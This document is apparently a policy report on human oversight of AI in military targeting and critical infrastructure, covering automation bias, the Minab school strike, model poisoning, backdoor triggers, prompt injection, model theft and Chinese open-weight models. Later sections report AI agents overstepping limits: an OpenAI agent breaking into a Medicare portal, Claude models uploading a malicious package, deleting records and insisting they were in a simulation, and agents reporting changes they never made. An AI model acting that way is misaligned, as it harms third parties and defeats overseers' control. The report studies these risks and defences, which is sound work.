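Staff in a military campaign or a control room have to catch errors as they come up, without the time available to analysts who recheck images months later. All four positions rely on these staff. Those who want to field AI quickly expect its users to spot bad outputs. A safety case for a decision-support system usually assumes that an operator will stop some of the system's mistakes. Advocates of bounded use need a person wherever a limiter cannot check the output, and opponents of autonomous weapons want a person to choose each target.

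Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in that war, promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But a person who makes the final decision can still approve a mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Two wrong targets get through if reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and 18 get through if they catch 10%. No armed force appears to publish the share of errors its reviewers catch.

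### Why people accept bad advice and reject good advice

Automation bias can make people miss a problem that the machine did not flag, or follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both effects in 1999 by having students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid caught 97% of the events they were supposed to report. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only 59% of the events it did not flag. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges showed otherwise and they knew the gauges were reliable.

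Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but even experienced people miss many of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Part of the reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a suggested answer after seeing it first. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models encourage this by giving articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. Coordinates can be accurate to a metre without showing who is inside the building. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that developers tune many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference.

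People also ignore sound advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore both reject good advice and accept bad advice, and telling people to trust the AI less would address only the second error.

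*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. But the researchers did not assign anyone a level of knowledge, so people who knew a little may have differed in other ways, and most participants had never identified aircraft professionally. The results therefore don't establish that a short course on AI could make soldiers worse reviewers.

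Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28% before it was introduced to 22% afterwards. Other things may have changed in those months, and a doctor's task differs from an intelligence analyst's, but the fall was large and quick. The same loss of skill in a control room would weaken operators' ability both to check the AI and to take over manually.

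Most of this evidence comes from students, online volunteers and doctors. There is much less from targeting cells or control rooms under pressure.

### How long a reviewer has

If all of a day's targets pass through one queue, the time available for each is 86,400 seconds divided by the number of targets. With several teams working in parallel, multiply that time by the number of teams. The lowest rate below is the average over the 38 days of strikes on Iran, the middle one is roughly the first day's total, and the highest comes from a book about Project Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite.

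| Targets a day | Time for each, one queue | Time for each, 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 5 minutes 46 seconds |

These figures are based on teams that work without pause, so keeping 20 teams on duty around the clock would take at least 40 working 12-hour shifts. The figures also exclude work done beforehand. Analysts examine many fixed targets, such as bases and radar sites, years before a war, so on the day of a strike a reviewer may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. The Pentagon has not said how many teams it used or how long they took.

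To check a target properly, an analyst has to identify it from evidence other than the AI's label, find out how old that evidence is, and compare a recent image with earlier ones. Someone must also look for schools, clinics and other protected places nearby, estimate who will be there at the time of the strike, and work out how far the blast will reach. A lawyer may then advise the commander. If all this took a team two hours, which is only a guess, checking 1,000 targets a day would require 83 teams on duty around the clock, and 20 teams could check 240 a day.

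A vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, quoted by Malay Mail (2026), asked how far people really review each listed target before authorising it. With 17 seconds for each target, they could do little more than read the entry. At the military campaign's average rate, 20 teams could have reviewed the targets seriously, so the answer depends heavily on staffing and how unevenly the targets arrived.

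Plant operators can also receive alarms faster than they can check them. An operator who gets a low-pressure alarm should compare it with a second sensor, look at the trend, see whether anyone is working on the line, and perhaps radio a colleague to check the pump. British industry guidance treats about one alarm every 10 minutes as manageable in normal running. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two seconds. No AI was involved. Software that groups related alarms might have helped the operators, but they would then have depended on its grouping without time to check it.

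### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system can classify an object on radar and fire at it automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 on 2 April. Patriot followed fixed rules written by engineers rather than a learned model, but its crews had much the same job as people who supervise AI today.

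The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

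After that, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, on 2 April a crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and made its launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired without anyone giving the order. The commanders had added a human check without working out what the system would do once a crew made the launchers ready.

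The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot in 2005. It counted nine engagements with enemy missiles during a period when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification would produce dangerous mistakes. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It also recognised that the Army had made the system so automatic because a crew facing a heavy missile attack may have no time to deliberate.

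### Reports of 20-second reviews in Israel

The best-known account of rushed target review appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he had the same name as a militant.

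The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the relevant definitions. The army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did, so people could have skipped checks that the rules required. Outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second review was without records of how long reviewers took and how often they rejected a recommendation. Just Security relies on the same kind of reporting when it warns that human oversight may become a formality if operators lose the expertise to question a recommendation.

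### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Military investigators preliminarily concluded that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

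The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. The American broadcaster KEYT reported that in April investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. The public account therefore rests mostly on what officials have told reporters.

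Those officials broadly agree that the Americans used old data. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that a wall appeared between them between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed and recorded the changes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note went unseen because the analyst's system was not connected to the main database.

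Officers are expected to verify the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target with newer imagery when the data is old, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to do so, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports.

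AI's role is less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of later reporting from inside the investigation, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with poor intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

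If that account is right, this was an unusual form of automation bias. The staff accepted a wrong answer from Maven and also assumed that it was performing a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. That assumption may have made their own check seem less necessary. A test of Maven's accuracy at recognising buildings would not have revealed this problem.

Nobody has established publicly whether Maven, Claude or a person put the school on the target list. Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times text in the Oman Observer says it does not directly create targets. The Pentagon may not always know what part AI played in a strike. When pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI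 warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

It is also unclear how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target, so Minab is weaker evidence about speed than many critics suggest. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They could have approved it even after studying the same file for an hour, but a recent image might have revealed the error in five minutes. Haste may still have contributed if it was why officials ignored the warnings, but public accounts do not establish whether it was.

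The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to raise such doubts. Its programme to reduce civilian harm, launched in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The department's inspector general later found that officials had started closing it down despite a legal duty to keep it (Army Times, 2026, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each.

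Congress discussed the wider problem on 16 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose five witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None spoke for the Pentagon, so their testimony is expert opinion about human control and cannot replace the unpublished investigation.

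### Which remedies work, and what they cost

The costs below are for 20 teams that together review 1,000 targets a day, or 50 each. They are rough calculations, not measurements.

| Remedy | Cost in operating speed |
|---|---|
| Train staff on faulty advice | None during operations, though staff need time off duty beforehand |
| Make reviewers wait 30 seconds before approving | 25 minutes a day for each team |
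| Show the AI's confidence and the age of its data | A few seconds a target |
| Add 50 false cases a day | 5% more reviews |
| Have a second team check against a separate source | Twice as many teams or half as many targets, plus any wait for new images |

Training works best when people experience the machine's failures. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant using an automated aid to diagnose faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that teaching students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what an automated aid had missed. A utility could include wrong advice in its simulator exercises at little cost. An army that gets a new model every 30 days would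 have to keep updating the exercises.

A delay helps if people use it to think. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's advice on meals, such as making them wait for it or give their own answer first. Together these reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Staff under pressure may therefore find ways around a delay. A delay would also not have helped a reviewer in Minab who only had the old file, and a Patriot crew under real missile attack would not have had time for one.

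Showing users how uncertain an AI is takes little time. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter found in 2006 that pilots flying a simulator in icy conditions had fewer stalls when they saw continuous updates on their decision aid's confidence. But this works only if low confidence goes with error. The Air Force's experimental missile-finding tool reported high confidence even when it was usually wrong, so displaying that confidence would have misled its users even more. Such mistakes are especially hard to catch because, as Agarwal and colleagues found, people make less effort when the AI is confident. The age of the data is a more dependable warning. A line reading "last image: 2013" needs no estimate from the model, and a simple rule could block approval until someone had looked at a newer image.

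Inserting false cases among real ones counters the boredom of looking for something rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security agencies already insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. A targeting cell could insert deliberately wrong targets for its reviewers to catch, provided the software made it impossible to send one to a weapon.

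The false cases planted in the test would also provide the missing catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The estimate holds only for errors like those in the test, so reviewers who catch every hospital planted as a false target may still miss a school that the database lists as a barracks.

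A second review takes the most resources of any remedy and can be nearly useless if both reviewers rely on the same information. In the 2000 experiment, pairs of students were as likely as individuals to miss events and follow bad instructions. Suppose 10 of 20 wrong targets come from old database entries that look normal in the file, and a reviewer catches 80% of the other 10. The first reviewer catches eight. A second reviewer with the same file catches 1.6 more on average, for a total of 9.6. If the second reviewer instead has current images and catches 80% of all the remaining errors, the total rises to 17.6.

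In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill with a similar requirement. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The old entry on Minab could have met that requirement, because it was itself a non-AI source. Requiring a recent source would have been more useful there.

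Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software can compare thousands of old and new images far faster than analysts can, so this may recover some of the time a second review takes. However, staff could repeat the mistake they made with Maven unless they know exactly what the new software checks and regularly test it with planted errors.

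Targeting cells have time for most of these remedies when the target is a fixed building, which will usually still be there in two hours. They have time for fewer when it is a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes. Many plant alarms leave operators time to check a second sensor. When a decision must be made within seconds, as with an incoming missile, a person can do little more than accept the machine's recommendation.

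## Can the AI be manipulated, stolen or exceed its orders?

A crew with seconds to accept a machine's recommendation has no time to notice that someone has tampered with the machine, possibly years earlier. Developers train a model on data, suppliers pass the model on, and users connect it to sensors, documents and tools and later install updates. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, as the table shows for a waterworks.

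| Stage | What an attacker could do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add false records, known as poisoning | The model learns that a dangerous chlorine dose is normal |
| Finished model | Build in a hidden trigger | The model works well until a certain phrase or reading appears |
| Supply chain | Republish an altered copy of a popular model | The works installs the copy and trusts the name |
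| Sensors and cameras | Send false readings or show misleading patterns | The model responds correctly to conditions that do not exist |
| Documents and tools | Hide instructions in a pump manual | The maintenance assistant emails a network diagram to a stranger |
| Updates | Tamper with a new version | Every customer gets the same fault at once |
| Model in use | Steal it or copy it from its answers | The attacker looks for weaknesses in private |

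The data collected to train a model can help an attacker even if the model works perfectly. CISA and its partners warn that gathering readings from many sites in one place, as training often requires, gives an intruder the information to plan more precise physical damage.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly's team trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and planted documents containing a trigger phrase in the training data. About 250 documents were enough to poison the model at every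 size, although the largest model had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The study suggests that buyers cannot rely on a model's size to protect them. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could make an agent open a valve, because the trigger only made the models produce gibberish and all of them were much smaller than frontier models.

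In a January 2025 medical study, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model gave harmful answers more often but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so test scores alone may not reveal such tampering to a buyer. Checking the model's answers against a separate database of medical facts caught about 92% of the harmful content. A plant operator could similarly check a model's advice against engineering rules written without the model.

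Hidden triggers are harder to find than general bad advice. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Long testing would not reliably expose it either. If the trigger is one of a million equally likely codes, 3,000 random trials have a 0.3% chance of including it. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on how often the model fails on inputs like those in the test, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use a different input.

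Testers who have the model's weights (the file of learned numbers) can search those instead. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from the weights. It works best on triggers that always produce the same output. Customers who rent a model through a cloud service cannot use the scanner.

An attacker would need access to the plant's records or its supplier to poison the small predictive models used near plant machinery. Getting that access is much harder than publishing web pages, but the owner of such a model is less likely to employ anyone who would notice the poisoning.

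### False readings and misleading patterns

An attacker who controls the sensors may not need to tamper with the model. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while replaying earlier, normal readings to the operators. An anomaly detector fed those readings would have found nothing unusual.

Models can catch some false readings because physical measurements have to agree. If 100 cubic metres of water an hour enter a tank and 80 leave, the tank must gain 20. An intruder who falsifies only the level creates a mismatch, but one who falsifies all three readings can make them agree. Yao Liu and colleagues showed in 2009 that power grids have the same weakness: an attacker who knows the grid's layout and controls enough meters can distort the operator's estimate of its state without setting off the standard check for bad data. A few well-protected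 meters that report by a separate route make this much harder.

An attacker can also fool image recognition without hacking anything, by changing what the camera sees. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and software misread it in about 85% of the frames filmed from a moving car. In 2022 Andrew Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on and around real cars, which made an aerial detector less likely to find the cars. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box to get past a detector used the same approach without any mathematics.

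Public tests of this kind on military equipment are scarce. DARPA notes that researchers have usually tested poisoning, misleading patches and model theft under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown". The real risk could be lower than laboratory results imply, because mud, distance and a changing angle may spoil a printed patch. It could also be higher, because an enemy can combine the patch with jamming, decoys and network intrusion.

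DARPA's SABER programme is meant to test how well battlefield AI withstands attack. It will form a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, with expertise in cyberattacks and physical deception. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two test systems: a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team has to consider several sensors at once, since a pattern that fools a colour camera may not fool a thermal one. It will also receive different amounts of information about each system, so that DARPA can see how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge.

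Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess AI already on the battlefield for such vulnerabilities. The Pentagon has therefore fielded these systems without knowing how well they would withstand a capable enemy. SABER does not appear to have published results yet, and even good results would cover only two vehicles, whose software will keep changing.

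### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence in a supplier's manual can have the same effect as a command from the operator. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers who had been harmed.

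In a public contest reported by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. Even a low rate is a problem because an attacker can usually try again. If an agent obeys one hidden instruction in 100, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 100 instructions has a 63% chance that at least one will work.

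The harm then depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that only writes summaries may mislead its reader. One that can also send email may leak data, and one that can change set points may change how the plant runs. The enemy writes the intercepted messages and captured documents that military planning assistants read, and may expect software to read them.

### Stealing and copying models

A thief can take a model's weights, or imitate the model by training another one on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have distilled American models since at least late 2024. They extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) over millions of requests, many of them sent through proxy services that hid who was asking.

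The agencies mainly describe the theft of a model as a commercial and strategic loss. For a soldier, the greater danger is that an enemy with a copy can secretly test camouflage patterns against it thousands of times, then use the one that works. If a drone that carries its recognition model crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy may get that copy from the wreck. Encryption helps, but an army should assume the enemy will eventually get the model, and should be ready to replace it.

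The agencies advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation, which could hurt infrastructure operators. One warning sign is a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. A utility that signs up during a storm and starts analysing thousands of fault reports might look much the same. If the supplier then gave it slightly wrong answers on purpose, the utility's engineers would have no way to tell. Contracts for critical infrastructure should forbid this and require the supplier to block suspicious accounts openly.

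### Chinese models with public weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They found that American businesses use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove, and to DJI's drones, which operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines came to use.

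Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product.

The investigation's case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb runs its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). None of the three companies runs a plant, so the investigation is better evidence of how easily Chinese models spread than of what they would do in a control room.

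A model on a utility's own computers, with no outside connection, cannot send data to China. It might still behave differently in ways that ordinary tests would miss, as the committees warn. In November 2025, for example, CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reported that 19% of the code it requested from DeepSeek-R1 had severe security flaws. The figure was 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubted that this was deliberate and thought it more likely a side effect of political training, but a buyer would get the flawed code either way. In September 2025 a NIST centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions in simulated tasks. Both results concern models that are now more than a year old.

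There is also a good case for these models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors, and the committees concede that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. An open model also suits a plant because it can run on site, no vendor can withdraw it, and it stays the same until the operator changes it, so test results remain valid for longer. Testers can also examine its weights for triggers. American open models would offer all of this too, which is why the committees want the country to build better ones.

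The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and spreads security weaknesses even when Beijing takes no action. The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Users would then lose future versions and fixes, but copies they had already downloaded would keep running. The committees say that replacing such a model can take months, which is substantial work but much less than replacing the radios on every tower.

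Barring these models from control functions seems justified, since nobody can yet rule out a hidden trigger and the savings are small compared with the damage one could do. The case is much weaker for a tool that summarises maintenance records and has no connection to the plant. A rule based on nationality also leaves a gap, because anyone can put poisoned pages on the web that an American developer may collect as training data. Voluntary advice may not be enough either. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to get a lower initial price.

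### Agents that overstep with no attacker

Some agents that nobody had tampered with have still broken into systems. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, without a private account or password, got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

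OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an address for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the company had taken too long. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response.

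Anthropic's cases began as hacking exercises in which testers asked Claude models to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left a connection open. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins, and the company reported a fourth in September.

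Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it identified its mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

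In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning had also been biased towards whatever let them continue. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence against this hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

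### What this means for plants and military networks

The Medicare case is more relevant to a utility because OpenAI's agent had an ordinary research task and nobody had asked it to attack anything. A maintenance agent that cannot open a pump's fault history might likewise look for another way to reach it. On a military network, an agent blocked from one intelligence database could try to get the same material from another and expose it to people without clearance.

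The Claude cases raise a problem for testing. Engineers often test control software on a simulated copy of the plant before they connect it to the real one. An agent that has spent months in the copy may treat the real pumps as simulated, and strange readings in an emergency could strengthen that impression. Telling the agent that the plant is real may not be enough, given how Mythos 5 handled such evidence.

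None of these incidents involved a power station, a waterworks or a weapon. The agents ran without the safeguards of public products, and Anthropic's had been told to hack. Anthropic found no sign in its cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would overstep. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But Anthropic had designed the exercise so that it could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits.

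### Defences and where they stop

The first defence is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job requires. Letting the agent contact only a short list of approved addresses would have protected the Medicare portal, though it would also have blocked some useful sources nobody had thought to list. Withholding passwords would not have helped, because the agent didn't use one. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Everyone involved thought the environments were isolated, so a plant should check its own isolation before the agent starts work by trying to reach outside systems from the agent's position.

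Separating data from commands limits prompt injection. In CaMeL, a design published by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools, and an ordinary program tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It prevents text in a manual from being treated as a command, but it does not correct false information in the manual, such as a wrong pressure limit.

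Filters that try to recognise malicious text are weaker. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and the attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' inventors had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Adversarial testing is therefore informative only if the testers know the defence and have time to work on it, and even then it finds only the problems they think to test for. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict its incidents because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

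Provenance checks establish where data and software came from. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a model since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier's training data were clean. In 2020 intruders inserted malicious code into an update for Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

Anthropic could find the Claude incidents only because it had logs, but its first search missed one set of transcripts, and it later had to scan 481 million. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, would reliably have caught such behaviour. Another monitor, which reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Joo and Kim's agents also reported changes they had never made.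 A plant should therefore judge an agent by the commands that reach the equipment and by readings from sensors that the agent cannot alter.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, takes little effort, and every operator should practise it. It can restore a set point, but it cannot repair a damaged pump or undo a data leak, and the earlier version may have been poisoned in the same way.

### What would justify giving an agent control

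Trials in which an AI stays within its orders do little to rule out rare overreach. Anthropic's July scan found that models attacked real systems in six of about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic thought they could have reached the internet. At that rate, a buyer who ran 3,000 trials would have an 88% chance of seeing no attacks. The models may have had no way to reach the internet in many of the 141,000 runs, so the rate among runs where they did could be much higher.

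Testers would learn more from tasks the agent cannot complete within its limits. They could lock it out of a valve it needs, or give it a target the plant cannot reach, and count how often it stops and reports the problem. About 300 such trials without an overstep would support a claim that it oversteps in less than 1% of such cases, provided the trials resemble real work. Even a 1% rate would be too high to rely on the agent alone to stay within its limits, because an agent that met 10 such obstacles a day would overstep about once every 10 days.

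So the limits have to hold even when the agent ignores them. Before an agent controls a plant, a red team with full knowledge of the design should take full control of the agent and try to get a dangerous command past the limiter, alter the logs or reach another network. This is easier than proving that nobody can manipulate the agent, because the limiter is small and does not change with every new model. Some trials should use real but spare equipment, because Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and nobody knows how well such results apply to real settings.

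The operator should also let the red team tamper with a sensor and measure how long staff take to notice, disconnect the agent and run the plant without it. If they need 40 minutes and the plant can become dangerous in 20, the agent should not have control, even if it did well in the other tests.

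## Does AI help the attackers or the defenders of infrastructure more?

A utility that keeps AI agents out of its plant can still face attackers who use them. Supporters of quick adoption argue that utilities therefore need AI to keep up. The strength of that argument depends on which parts of an attack AI makes easier, and on whether it helps defenders as much in stopping attacks and repairing weaknesses.

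### What an attack on a plant requires

An attacker who wants to damage a plant usually has to enter one of its networks, move towards the OT, learn how the process works, and send commands that cause physical harm before the operators or the safety system intervene.

Attackers have often been able to get in and move around fairly easily. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes a review by the security firm Dragos, which says that attackers at many industrial sites can get from the office network to operations with limited resistance. Attackers have much less often understood the industrial process itself.

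Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) illustrates its claim with two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder forced valves in the refrigeration system to stay open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Sending commands to the valves was easy, but the intruder had to know which positions would wreck a compressor. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water plants, could spread by USB, but its developers never finished the part that would have altered the equipment. A coding error also made the program delete itself.

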